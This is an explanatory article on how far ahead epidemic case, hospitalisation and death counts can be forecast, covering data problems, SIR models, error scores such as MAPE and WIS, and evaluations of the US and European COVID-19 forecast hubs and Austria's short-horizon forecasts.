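# How far ahead epidemic case counts can be forecast, and how reliable projections of several hundred days are

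## What does an epidemic forecast predict, and how is it scored?

An epidemic forecast predicts how many people a disease will infect, put in hospital or kill over the coming days, weeks or months. Health services use these forecasts to plan beds, staff and supplies. Organised forecasting is fairly recent. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started an influenza forecasting challenge, FluSight, in 2013, and similar efforts followed for Ebola, dengue and COVID-19, according to the survey *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2022).

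The origin of a forecast is the date on which the forecaster makes it, and the forecast may use no later data. The horizon is the time from the origin to the date of the predicted count, so a forecast made on 1 March for 29 March has a horizon of four weeks. Researchers also make retrospective forecasts, computed after the event from data up to some earlier date. These are a fair test only if they use the figures as they stood on that date, because health agencies keep correcting their figures for months.

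### What the counts measure

Nobody observes the number of infections directly. Health authorities publish reported cases, which count only people who tested positive and whose results reached the authority. Infections can far outnumber reported cases. *A Modified SIR Model for the COVID-19 Contagion in Italy* (Calafiore, Novara and Possieri, 2020) estimated the ratio of infections to detected cases along with the model's other unknowns, and got about 63 from Italian data up to 30 March 2020. Its regional estimates ranged from 11 in Valle d'Aosta to 92 in Basilicata, with the search capped at 100. Some of that spread may reflect real differences in testing, but it also suggests that the ratio is hard to estimate from case data. The ratio changes over time as well. If a country doubles its testing, reported cases rise even if no more people fall ill, so a forecast of cases depends partly on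 how much testing there will be.

Hospital admissions and deaths depend less than case counts do on who gets tested. When the US public health emergency ended in May 2023, CDC made hospital admissions its primary COVID-19 indicator. Two months earlier, Johns Hopkins University had stopped updating its repository, which had supplied case and death counts to much of the research in this field (Our World in Data, 2023).

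Each series can be given as an incident count, which is the number of new cases, admissions or deaths in a day or week, or as a cumulative count, which is the running total since the epidemic began. Published cumulative counts sometimes fall, although a true running total cannot, and COVID-19 Data Hub, a compilation of official figures, warns users that daily counts derived from its totals may therefore be negative. *What Happens When the World's Most Popular COVID-19 Dashboard Can't Get Data?* (Barone, 2021) describes how the United Kingdom reported negative case numbers in spring 2021 after finding thousands of false positives. It also describes how, in April 2020, a source feeding the Johns Hopkins dashboard added three digits to the count for one Florida county, multiplying it a thousandfold overnight. The Johns Hopkins figures are also dated by when a case or death was reported, not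 by when the test or death occurred, as Our World in Data's *Data on COVID-19 (coronavirus)* notes. Forecasters usually work with weekly totals, which remove the weekend dips but not the spikes that occur when a backlog is reported all at once.

### Why recoveries are the weakest series

Unlike positive tests and deaths, recoveries mostly go unrecorded, because people with mild illness get better at home and nobody checks. The Johns Hopkins repository stopped supplying recovery counts on 23 March 2020. Three days later, Schaback (2020) wrote in *Modelling Recovered Cases and Death Probabilities for the COVID-19 Outbreak* that Germany did not register recoveries at all. Schaback tried to estimate the missing counts using the German rule of thumb that a person with mild or no symptoms has recovered after 14 days. Total recoveries should then equal the total cases confirmed up to two weeks earlier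 minus total deaths to date. For Italy on 14 March, this gave 888 minus 1,266, or minus 378 recoveries, because many of the dead had tested positive less than two weeks before.

The series was back by early April, but its data were weak. In *COVID-19*, a CNN story carried by KXLF, a university spokesman said that recoveries outside China were country-level estimates based on local media reports and might be substantially too low. The definition of recovery also changed. Oregon's health authority, OHA (2020), at first telephoned patients to ask about symptoms. In May it began counting anyone still alive 60 days after falling ill as recovered, and in October it stopped reporting that count.

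Many countries never produced an official count of recoveries. In December 2020 Devex, a news outlet on international development, listed Serbia, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United Kingdom among them. As a result, 99% of people who had ever tested positive in Serbia were counted as still ill, as were 96% in the United Kingdom. US data had a milder form of the same problem. *Monitoring the pandemic* (2021) found that total confirmed cases as of 45 days earlier still mostly exceeded total recoveries and deaths to date, which would imply implausibly long illnesses. Johns Hopkins withdrew its recovery data permanently from 4 August 2021, in a notice titled *Recovery data to be discountinued* [sic].

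Missing recoveries also distort estimates of how many people are currently infected. Modellers commonly calculate this number as confirmed cases minus recoveries minus deaths, a formula that *On COVID-19 Modelling* (2020) sets out for the Johns Hopkins data. Anyone whose recovery goes unrecorded is therefore counted as still infected. A model can closely match the published recovery curve and still be a poor guide to how many people recovered.

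### Forecasts and scenario projections

A forecast states what its maker expects to happen, while a scenario projection states what would happen if certain assumptions about vaccines, variants or behaviour held. *Short-term forecasts*, a CDC training presentation for health departments, describes forecasts as predicting the burden of disease over the coming days and weeks, and scenario models as comparing possible futures. It distinguishes both from nowcasts, which estimate the current situation from partly reported data.

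Errors in scenario projections and forecasts have to be scored differently. Suppose a scenario assumes that 80% of adults accept a vaccine, and 60% do. The gap between projection and outcome then combines the model's error with the effect of the wrong assumption, so it would be unfair to attribute all of it to the model. In a forecast, a wrong guess about uptake counts as forecast error, because predicting uptake was part of the task. Long extrapolations from fitted models fall somewhere between the two. A 300-day extrapolation, whether it is called a forecast or a projection, usually rests on the unstated assumption that contact patterns, immunity and the virus will go on as they did in the fitting period.

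### The main kinds of model

Data-driven models extrapolate from past data. The simplest are growth curves, such as the S-shaped logistic curve, which modellers fit directly to the counts without describing how infection spreads. Time-series models predict the next value from recent values and recent forecast errors; the best known is ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average). Neural networks learn such relationships from large collections of past data, often with extra inputs such as people's movements or online searches. Agent-based models simulate individuals and their contacts. Hybrids combine a description of transmission with a statistical or neural component, and an ensemble combines the forecasts of several models into one.

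Compartment models move people between states. In the SIR model these are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R), in a population of size N:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

β is the rate at which an infected person would infect others if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover, so 1/γ is the average length of an infection. The forecaster fits the model by choosing β, γ and the starting numbers so that the curves follow the data, then runs the equations forward. Variants add a state for people who are infected but not yet infectious (the SEIR model) or for people who have died.

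In the second equation, the number of infected people grows as long as βS/N is larger than γ. The ratio of the two, (β/γ) × (S/N), is the effective reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person infects at a given time. With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 per day, an infection lasts ten days on average and the reproduction number starts at 2. It reaches 1 when half the population is no longer susceptible, after which the number of infected people shrinks. In a real epidemic, the reproduction number also changes when people behave differently, a vaccine arrives or a new variant spreads, and a constant β accounts for none of these.

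### Measures of error

The most common score for single-number forecasts is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides the distance between each forecast and its outcome by the outcome, then averages the results over all the forecasts. It is easy to interpret, but it penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. A forecast of 1,000 cases when 2,400 occur is 58% off, while a forecast of 2,400 when 1,000 occur is 140% off. Underestimates can be off by at most 100%, while overestimates have no limit, so MAPE favors models that tend to forecast too low. It is also undefined when the outcome is zero, and it doesn't account for how sure the forecaster was.

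Forecasters publish prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside these intervals. If 95% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes, the forecaster was badly overconfident. Good coverage is not enough, because anyone can get it by issuing uselessly wide intervals.

The weighted interval score (WIS) puts width and misses into one number. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out the version now in use. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Its interval score is the width, u − l, plus a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which y falls outside. The WIS combines these scores over K intervals with the error of the median m:

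WIS = (½ × |y − m| + the sum over all intervals of α/2 × interval score) / (K + ½)

For example, a forecast might have a median of 1,000 new cases, a 50% interval of 800 to 1,300 and a 95% interval of 500 to 2,000. The outcome might then be 2,400.

| Part of the forecast | Score before weighting | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2,400 − 1,000 = 1,400 | 0.5 | 700 |
| 50% interval | 500 + 4 × 1,100 = 4,900 | 0.25 | 1,225 |
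| 95% interval | 1,500 + 40 × 400 = 17,500 | 0.025 | 437.5 |

The contributions add up to 2,362.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 945 cases. Lower is better. A forecast of 1,000 with no intervals would have scored 1,400, because the WIS of a single number is its absolute error. The intervals therefore improved the score, even though the outcome fell outside both. A forecast with the same median but narrower intervals, 950 to 1,050 for the 50% interval and 850 to 1,200 for the 95% interval, would have scored about 1,314. If the outcome had been 1,100, the forecast with narrower intervals would have scored better, with 54 compared with 85 for the original.

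The weighted interval score (WIS) is "proper", so forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting anything other than what they believe. In practice, teams submit a median and 11 intervals, the format used by the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects US forecasts from many groups. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the WIS the field's de facto standard, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) scores its neural and compartment models on the same 11 interval levels.

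There is disagreement about whether the WIS is too lenient. An older alternative, the logarithmic score, depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and it penalises a near-zero probability very severely. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of the number of hospital beds needed, one centred on 60 and a narrower one centred on 80, when the true need turns out to be 190. The first gets the better logarithmic score because its longer tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second gets the better WIS because it was closer. The second would also have been more useful to a hospital manager, though both would have left the hospital far short of beds. Bracher and colleagues concede that the logarithmic score may be more suitable where a single misguided forecast would be very harmful.

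Because the WIS is in units of cases, large places and large waves dominate any average. One remedy is to take logarithms of forecasts and outcomes before scoring, so that the score reflects relative error. *Forecastability of infectious disease time series* (White and León, 2026) does this for US states of very different sizes. The other remedy is to compare each model with a baseline, usually last week's count carried forward, with an interval based on the size of past changes in the series. If the baseline had scored 1,260 in the example above, the model's relative WIS would be 945/1,260, or 0.75, where any value below 1 means the model scored better than the baseline.

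When models don't cover every week or place, evaluators compare each pair on the targets both cover, take the geometric mean of each model's score ratios, and rescale the results so that the baseline equals 1. Interpreting a relative WIS requires knowing the baseline. *EpiFlow* uses an ARIMA model as its baseline, so its figures are not comparable with those measured against last week's count.

### How a cumulative count hides a bad forecast

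A low MAPE on cumulative case counts is weak evidence of skill, because most of a cumulative total is already known when the forecast is made. Suppose a country has recorded 100,000 cases, and a model predicts 2,000 new cases for the next week but 4,000 occur. The forecast of new cases is 50% too low, yet the cumulative forecast is 102,000 against an actual 104,000, an error of 1.9%. Even a forecast of no new cases would have a cumulative error of less than 4%. If the country had already recorded a million cases, the model's same forecast of 2,000 new cases would have a cumulative error of only 0.2%. This problem can be avoided by subtracting each projected total from the next and scoring the resulting new cases.

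Cumulative counts are also poor data for fitting a model, because one week's reporting error stays in every later total, whereas standard fitting methods assume that errors are independent. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, measured the effect in simulated outbreaks with a known transmission rate, using 500 data sets at each of three levels of noise. When they fitted a compartment model without random variation to the cumulative counts, its 99% confidence intervals for the basic reproduction number (the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible) contained the true value only about 25% of the time. Because the running total looks smooth, the model appears to fit it very well, and the forecast looks more precise than the data justify. King and colleagues advise fitting to the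 raw incident counts whenever possible and never to cumulative ones.

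## How quickly does accuracy fall over the first four weeks?

In the largest evaluations of COVID-19 forecasts, errors nearly doubled as the horizon grew from one week to four. Forecasts of deaths remained more reliable than forecasts of cases, and both were least accurate when counts were changing fast. Most of this evidence comes from forecast hubs, which collect forecasts from many teams every week in a common format. The teams submit before anyone knows the outcome, so they cannot tune their models to it.

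### US deaths

The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored the hub's forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. It included only models with complete forecasts in at least 47 of those weeks. This left 556,050 predictions from 28 models, including the hub's own baseline and ensemble.

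Every model was less accurate at four weeks than at one, and the error across all the teams that covered the 50 states was about 76% higher. The baseline, which repeats the latest week's count, had an average weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) of 35.8 at one week and 70.1 at four. Eleven models had a better average than the baseline at one week, with scores between 24.9 and 34.3, and 19 did at four weeks, with scores between 39.9 and 65.2.

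So the forecasts got worse while more of them beat the baseline, which can happen because the baseline gets worse even faster. Weekly deaths usually change little from one week to the next, so last week's count is hard to improve on at a one-week horizon. Over four weeks, a trend can change the count a lot. The baseline misses all of that change, so a model that predicts even part of it has an advantage.

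Suppose that deaths are rising by 50 a week, that a model foresees half of the rise, and that irregular reporting adds 100 to the error of any forecast. (Real errors don't add up this neatly.)

| Horizon | Baseline's error | Model's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 100 + 50 = 150 | 100 + 25 = 125 | 0.83 |
| 4 weeks | 100 + 200 = 300 | 100 + 100 = 200 | 0.67 |

The model's error grows by 60% but falls relative to the baseline's. The actual scores followed the same pattern, with the best average score 30% below the baseline's at one week and 43% below it at four. A hospital manager deciding how many beds to keep free needs to know the absolute error, which got worse.

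For most of this period, the hub's ensemble took the median of all submitted forecasts. Across the four horizons, it had a relative WIS of 0.61, the best of any model, and it was the only one to beat the baseline in every location. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes and its 50% intervals contained 53%. Most other models were overconfident, and in three of them the 95% intervals contained only about a third of outcomes. For most models, coverage changed little between the one-week and four-week horizons.

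In some periods, forecasts were less accurate than these averages suggest. Cramer and colleagues found that, within individual waves, models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and that this bias was larger at four weeks than at one. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes. The researchers also point out that judging models only on such periods would be unfair, because it would reward a model that predicts dramatic changes every week.

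Few teams forecast more than four weeks ahead. Two of them forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their average WIS was 2.9 to 4 times as high as at one week. The largest part of the increase came from deaths exceeding the forecasts, which suggests that the models assigned too little probability to another wave. Scores at eight and 20 weeks did not differ clearly overall, so most of the loss of accuracy had already happened by week eight.

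### US cases

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases that 24 teams made between August 2020 and December 2021. About 97% were for individual counties, about 280,000 were for states and territories, and about 5,000 were for the whole country.

Case forecasts did much worse against the baseline than death forecasts. Of the 28 death models, 18 beat the baseline, but only seven of more than 20 sets of case forecasts did so for states and territories, and 11 of 22 for the whole country. According to the abstract, "most" case forecasts beat the baseline, which these counts do not support. Case forecasts were also less accurate for small places than for large ones, even though local forecasts would be the most useful to act on.

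Teams were badly overconfident about cases. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographical level, and the 95% intervals contained as few as 23%. Only one model, LNQ-ens1, had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes at every level, but it stopped forecasting in June 2021 and so did not cover the Delta or Omicron waves.

WIS and coverage were both worse at four weeks than at one, but even one-week forecasts were sometimes unreliable. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals for states and territories contained fewer than half of the outcomes one week ahead. Coverage was even worse in the Omicron wave. CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, and in the last ensemble set it published that month, the reported number of cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

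Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the effective reproduction number to label each week in each state as increasing, peak, decreasing or nadir (the low point between waves). They compared scores across the four phases, adjusting for the number of cases.

| Phase | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Increasing | Least accurate; forecasts generally too low |
| Peak | More accurate; most teams still too low, some too high |
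| Decreasing | Second least accurate; forecasts generally too high |
| Nadir | More accurate, with the best coverage for nearly all teams |

Teams tended to recognise a trend when it was about to end. Forecasts of an increase were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks, and many teams predicted further decline for weeks when cases had already reached their low point. The baseline, which always predicts no change, beat most teams even while cases were rising or falling, because its wider, more realistic intervals helped more than the teams' knowledge of the epidemic's direction. Only the hub's ensemble and LNQ-ens1 beat the baseline in all four phases.

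### What a 50% error means

*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the same hub's forecasts of newly reported US cases. The models' mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) clustered just below 25% at one week and rose to about 50% at four weeks.

Four weeks ahead, about two-thirds of the models did no better than assuming that cases would stay at their latest level, which gave a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 48% over the whole period from July 2020 to January 2022. About a third did no better than extending the recent trend in a straight line, which gave a MAPE of 54%.

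The ranking of individual models in this study is unreliable because a model qualified if it had forecasts for a quarter of the dates, and the models covered different periods. The top-ranked model, IQVIA_ACOE_STAN, had a MAPE of 5%, compared with 31% for the next best, but it covered a short stretch in which cases never changed direction. The increase in error with the horizon is more trustworthy, because the hub's format called for forecasts of all four coming weeks at once, so the one-week and four-week errors come from much the same periods.

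Which periods were hardest to forecast also depends on whether error is measured by MAPE or WIS. The MAPE of the no-change forecast was 37% from September 2020 to mid-February 2021, which included the large winter wave, and 74% from then until late July 2021. Lopez and colleagues found that WIS was high for all models in December 2020 and January 2021 and low in June 2021. WIS is in units of cases, so it was highest in the largest wave. MAPE was highest when cases were few. Cases also fell for much of spring 2021, so repeating the latest count gave overestimates.

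### The European hub

European forecasts showed the same contrast between cases and deaths. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) funded a forecasting hub based on the American one. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the hub's first year, from March 2021 to March 2022. The hub covered 32 countries, and 29 models had enough forecasts to compare with the ensemble.

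For cases, the ensemble's relative WIS in the median country rose from 0.62 at one week to 0.9 at four, so its advantage over the baseline shrank from 38% to 10%. For deaths, it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. The ensemble's advantage was therefore slightly larger for cases at one week but larger for deaths by four weeks. Sherratt and colleagues advise users to put more weight on death forecasts than on case forecasts beyond two weeks.

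Coverage followed the same pattern. The ensemble's intervals for cases were about right at one week and increasingly too narrow after that, while its 95% intervals for deaths were about right at all four horizons. This looks much better than the American forecasts, which missed most outcomes one week ahead during a surge, but it is an average over a whole year, including quiet periods. Sherratt and colleagues also left out forecasts made around data points that were later revised by more than 5%. This probably made little difference, since the American results for cases barely changed when Lopez and colleagues removed revised weeks.

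The European results do not clearly repeat the American finding that death forecasts improved relative to the baseline as the horizon grew. The real-time ensemble became slightly worse relative to the baseline. But it began as a simple average of the models, and the hub switched to the median in July 2021 because a few extreme forecasts were distorting the result. Sherratt and colleagues later recalculated the ensemble using the median throughout, and the table gives its average score as a ratio to the baseline's.

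| Horizon | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 2 weeks | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 3 weeks | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 4 weeks | 0.78 | 0.62 |

For cases, the ensemble's advantage over the baseline shrank with each additional week. For deaths, it grew until the third week and then shrank back to about where it started. The choice of ensemble mattered a great deal, because with a simple average the ratio would have been 1.12 for cases at four weeks and 1.81 for deaths at one week, both worse than the baseline.

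### Why deaths were easier to forecast than cases

Recent case counts contain a good deal of information about coming COVID-19 deaths, because death follows infection by about 19 days on average and many of the people who die test positive in the meantime. Of the 28 death models in the American evaluation, 24 used case data. Case forecasters have no comparable early signal. Internet searches, medical claims and online surveys have improved case forecasts modestly, according to Lopez and colleagues, and results from wastewater have been mixed.

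Cases also respond faster to changes in transmission. People with COVID-19 typically fall ill less than a week before the people they infect, so a forecast of cases four weeks ahead is mostly about people who have not yet caught the virus. It holds only if transmission and testing stay much as they are. Deaths change more gradually because some patients die soon after infection and others many weeks later, which turns a sharp spike in infections into a lower and longer rise in deaths. Reports of deaths also contain fewer errors and need fewer later corrections than reports of cases. Sherratt and colleagues add that vaccination changed the trend in deaths slowly during their study, which helped models that extrapolate from recent trends.

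The delay between infection and death makes deaths predictable, but it also makes death forecasts less useful. By the time deaths are certain to rise, it is too late to prevent the infections that cause them. An accurate case forecast would give more warning.

In *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends*, Bhatia, Parag and colleagues (2023) evaluated their own weekly forecasts of deaths in 81 countries between March and November 2020. The average error was 0.4 times the actual number of deaths at one week and 2.6 times at four. A few very large errors dominate the four-week average (standard deviation 28.3). In some countries, early forecasts predicted very large numbers of daily deaths that did not occur. The share of forecasts with an error smaller than the actual number of deaths fell less sharply, from 91% at one week to 66% at four. The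 50% intervals contained the actual number 56% of the time at one week and 46% at four.

These errors are not directly comparable with the MAPE of the American case forecasts, because Bhatia and colleagues averaged the error over every simulated path of the epidemic. A wide spread of paths therefore raised the error even when the central forecast was good. But their results suggest that the greater accuracy of death forecasts over case forecasts depends on a stable epidemic and some history to learn from.

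### Steady periods and turning points

Two linked studies of Germany and Poland show how much accuracy depends on conditions. The first, *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, covered October to December 2020, when both governments were tightening restrictions. It focused on forecasts one and two weeks ahead, because new restrictions affect these less. By early 2021 restrictions were fairly stable, and in the second, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, many of the 15 models beat a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead. The models still had trouble with the rebound in cases that the Alpha variant caused in March 2021.

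Seasonal respiratory illness is in some respects easier to forecast, because it returns every winter and forecasters can learn from past seasons. ECDC's later hub, RespiCast, collected forecasts of flu-like illness and acute respiratory infection in 26 countries during the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. At one to four weeks ahead, its ensemble consistently beat a forecast that repeated the last observed value, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025).

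Forecasts still have trouble predicting when an epidemic will turn. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, November 2026) reports on eight models that forecast, in real time, doctor visits for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. Each model was combined with a nowcast, and the nowcasts were mostly reliable, though some were too high after the Christmas break. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and most models beat simple benchmarks. But many predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For severe infections, they predicted a downturn in late January, but it came in mid-February. The ensemble was among the best performers but, unlike in earlier projects, did not consistently beat the individual models.

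Forecasts can be well calibrated over a season and still miss the peak, because coverage is averaged over all the weeks and only a few are near the peak. In the COVID-19 waves in Louisiana and Michigan, the American ensemble's forecasts were also too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling, yet its very wide 95% intervals contained at least 95% of outcomes. A German hospital that planned its winter staffing around the central forecast would have been under pressure for two or three weeks longer than expected.

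## How do forecasters decide how far ahead to publish?

Forecasts get gradually worse the further ahead they extend, so no week is an obvious place to stop. Forecasters have to decide how much error or misplaced confidence is too much. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub made this decision in September 2021, and its leaders published their reasons.

### The US hub shortens its forecasts

The hub's ensemble began forecasting cases in July 2020, up to four weeks ahead. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, who included the hub's leaders, wrote in September 2021 that they had chosen four weeks partly because of their experience forecasting influenza with CDC. In its first year, the ensemble repeatedly missed rapid rises and falls. After a preliminary evaluation in late August 2021, the hub cut its official forecasts twice in a month.

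| Official ensemble | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 6 September 2021 | 4 weeks | 28 days | 4 weeks |
| From 6 September | 2 weeks | 28 days | 4 weeks |
| From 27 September | 1 week | 14 days | 4 weeks |

The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 89% to 92% of outcomes one week ahead for cases, admissions and deaths. That share fell below 80% for cases at three and four weeks, but only to 88% for deaths at four weeks.

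The ensemble still beat the baseline on average for every outcome at every horizon. Its advantage for deaths grew from 33% at one week to 47% at four weeks, while its advantage for cases and admissions shrank. If the hub had required only that forecasts beat the baseline on average, it would have kept every forecast.

The week-by-week record was worse than the averages. In more than one wave, the 95% intervals for cases and admissions contained fewer than half of the outcomes for long stretches. The intervals for deaths had no such stretches. The hub's leaders had set no criteria in advance, but after seeing these results they settled on an informal rule. A forecast was reliable enough to publish if the coverage of its 95% intervals never stayed below 50% for more than three consecutive weeks. Nearly all the forecasts they suspended had broken this rule.

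Reich and colleagues chose the rule after seeing the data, so the results aren't an independent test of it, and a different threshold might have led to a different limit. Very wide intervals would also satisfy the rule, so they compared the ensemble's weighted interval score (WIS) with the baseline's in each week too. Death forecasts were nearly always better than the baseline, but case and admission forecasts were worse in a number of weeks, especially at long horizons during the Delta wave.

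Reich (2021), in the lecture *How to Forecast a Pandemic*, reported how individual models had performed over the preceding six months. Of the models forecasting deaths, 24 of 33 beat the baseline four weeks ahead, but only three of the 24 forecasting cases did so at three and four weeks.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub went on producing four-week forecasts of all three outcomes in a separate ensemble. It labelled these forecasts for research only, not for public health decisions. Reich and colleagues said they would reconsider the limits if they saw strong evidence of improvement, which would probably have to cover both the rise and the fall of another wave.

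Even one-week case forecasts failed in the next wave, Omicron, and CDC stopped posting them. Teams could still submit case forecasts, but the government would not summarise them until their performance had improved for a sustained period, according to the US health department's notice *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022). For the same reason, CDC stopped summarising forecasts of cumulative national deaths, though it still published forecasts of new deaths, as reported in The Christian Post's *Up to 88K COVID-19 deaths, 1 million hospitalizations possible*. The hub had based its limits on earlier waves, so they were reliable only to the extent that the next wave resembled those.

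### Ways to set a limit

Ecologists, who forecast things like fish stocks and plankton, call such a limit the "forecast horizon". *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the time at which a forecast's average quality falls below a chosen threshold. Epidemic forecasters use "horizon" for the distance to any predicted date, so "limit" is clearer here.

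The threshold can be arbitrary, which Petchey and colleagues consider good enough for basic research. It can also be the performance of a simple model, or a standard set by the people who will use the forecast. If users set the standard, Petchey and colleagues recommend agreeing on it before anyone runs the models.

Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024), in *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited*, put this into mathematical form. If S(t) is the average error score at horizon t, then the limit based on a comparison with a baseline is the first t at which

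1 − S(t) for the model / S(t) for the baseline < 0

With the WIS as the score, this is the first horizon at which relative WIS rises above 1. Wesselkamp and colleagues call this threshold natural but liberal, since a forecast can beat a poor baseline and still be poor. The alternative is to fix a tolerable error in the units of the thing predicted. How much error is tolerable depends on the user. They give the example of a weather forecast with a 2°C margin of error, which may suit most people but not a farmer whose crop is at risk. (Both limits describe a particular model. How far the best possible model could forecast is a separate, theoretical matter.)

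Coverage can also set the limit, as it did for the US hub. These criteria can give different limits even for a single set of forecasts. In an invented example, a region's forecasts of weekly hospital admissions have the following scores.

| Horizon | Model's WIS | Baseline's WIS | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 90 | 120 | 0.75 | 91% |
| 2 weeks | 170 | 200 | 0.85 | 84% |
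| 3 weeks | 261 | 290 | 0.90 | 76% |
| 4 weeks | 361 | 380 | 0.95 | 68% |

If the forecasts only have to beat the baseline, the region can publish all four weeks. If the 95% intervals have to contain at least 80% of outcomes, it should stop at two weeks. If its hospitals can tolerate a WIS of at most 100 admissions, it should stop at one week.

Forecasts also need to look far enough ahead to leave time to act. If hospitals need three weeks to bring in temporary nurses, a two-week forecast comes too late, however accurate it is, though it could still help them decide whether to postpone next week's planned operations. If three-week forecasts are overconfident, the hospitals have to either use one anyway or decide about the nurses without a forecast.

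A single limit can also leave out useful information. Petchey and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish a forecast that starts out excellent but fails quickly from one that is mediocre and declines slowly, and that quality can fall and then recover at longer horizons. Quality relative to a baseline can even rise with the horizon, as it did for the US ensemble's death forecasts. A model that did worse than the baseline at one week but better at four would have a limit of zero under the first-failure definition, even though its four-week forecasts were useful.

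### What an average over quiet months hides

Case counts change slowly during much of an epidemic, and almost any forecast does well in those periods. Suppose a model's 95% intervals contain 97% of outcomes in the 44 quiet weeks of a year and 40% in an eight-week surge. Its average coverage is 88%, which looks only slightly too low even though the intervals missed most outcomes during the surge. A longer quiet period would raise the average without making the surge forecasts better.

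Reich and colleagues warned that forecasts three to four weeks ahead can look accurate for many months and then perform badly for a sustained period. They also found that signals from digital sources, such as online activity, improved case forecasts modestly, but mostly while cases were stable. The benefit often disappeared when cases rose rapidly.

One very bad week is weak evidence against a model, because case counts in different states tend to move together and a surprise affects many states at once. In the extreme case, where all states moved in step, perfectly calibrated 95% intervals would miss in every state in one week out of 20. This is a good reason for the hub's rule to count consecutive weeks.

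The rule is harder to satisfy at longer horizons, because one surprise affects more forecasts. If a new variant makes cases jump without warning in the data, one-week forecasts miss only the first week of the jump, because forecasters can then see it and adjust. But by then they have already issued four-week forecasts for each of the first four weeks of the jump, and all four will miss. A single surprise can therefore break the three-week rule at a four-week horizon even if forecasters react immediately. This is strict but reasonable, because anyone relying on those forecasts would have had four wrong ones in a row.

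### Austria's case for short forecasts

Austria's official forecasters decided from the beginning not to publish long-term forecasts. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* (Bicher, Zuba and colleagues, 2022) describes three modelling teams that the government brought together in March 2020. Each week the teams combined their forecasts of confirmed cases for the next 8 to 14 days, a range they extended slightly over time. They used these to forecast the number of hospital and intensive-care beds needed over the next 21 days. The teams could forecast beds further ahead than cases because patients are admitted some time after testing positive and then stay for a while, on average 13.4 days in intensive care in early 2021.

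The forecasts helped the government decide whether to impose stay-at-home orders, which Austrian law allowed only when health care was in danger of running out of capacity. An official commission had judged that intensive care could cope with COVID-19 patients in up to 33% of its beds. The teams' main task was to estimate how likely COVID-19 occupancy was to exceed that level within the forecast period.

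Bicher and colleagues argue that errors in epidemic models multiply, so accurate forecasts typically reach only several days ahead. For scenarios spanning several weeks, months or years, they see no meaningful way to estimate the uncertainty. They also think that politicians and the public have trouble telling a forecast from a what-if calculation. In April 2020, Austria's chancellor said publicly that soon everyone would know someone who had died of COVID-19, based on another group's worst-case scenario of 100,000 deaths, or 1.1% of the population.

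They also argue that short forecasts can serve as an alarm. The models extend the recent trend, so a large error suggests that something about the epidemic has changed. In August 2020 the forecasts were repeatedly too low. Contact tracing showed a growing number of infections among people returning from south-eastern Europe, and Austria introduced new border restrictions at the end of the month.

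This kind of alarm only goes off after the change has begun. In October 2020 all three models missed the start of Austria's second wave, and the combined forecast for the week to 25 October was far too low. On 30 October the teams forecast that COVID-19 patients in intensive care would rise from 263 to 681 within 15 days, about 34% of all intensive-care beds. The health minister cited this forecast in calling for a second lockdown. The actual number was 585 on 14 November, and it peaked at 709 on 25 November. The forecast was somewhat too high for its target date but correctly indicated a steep rise. Its accuracy is hard to score more exactly because it assumed that the trend would continue, and the government introduced restrictions in early November to stop that trend.

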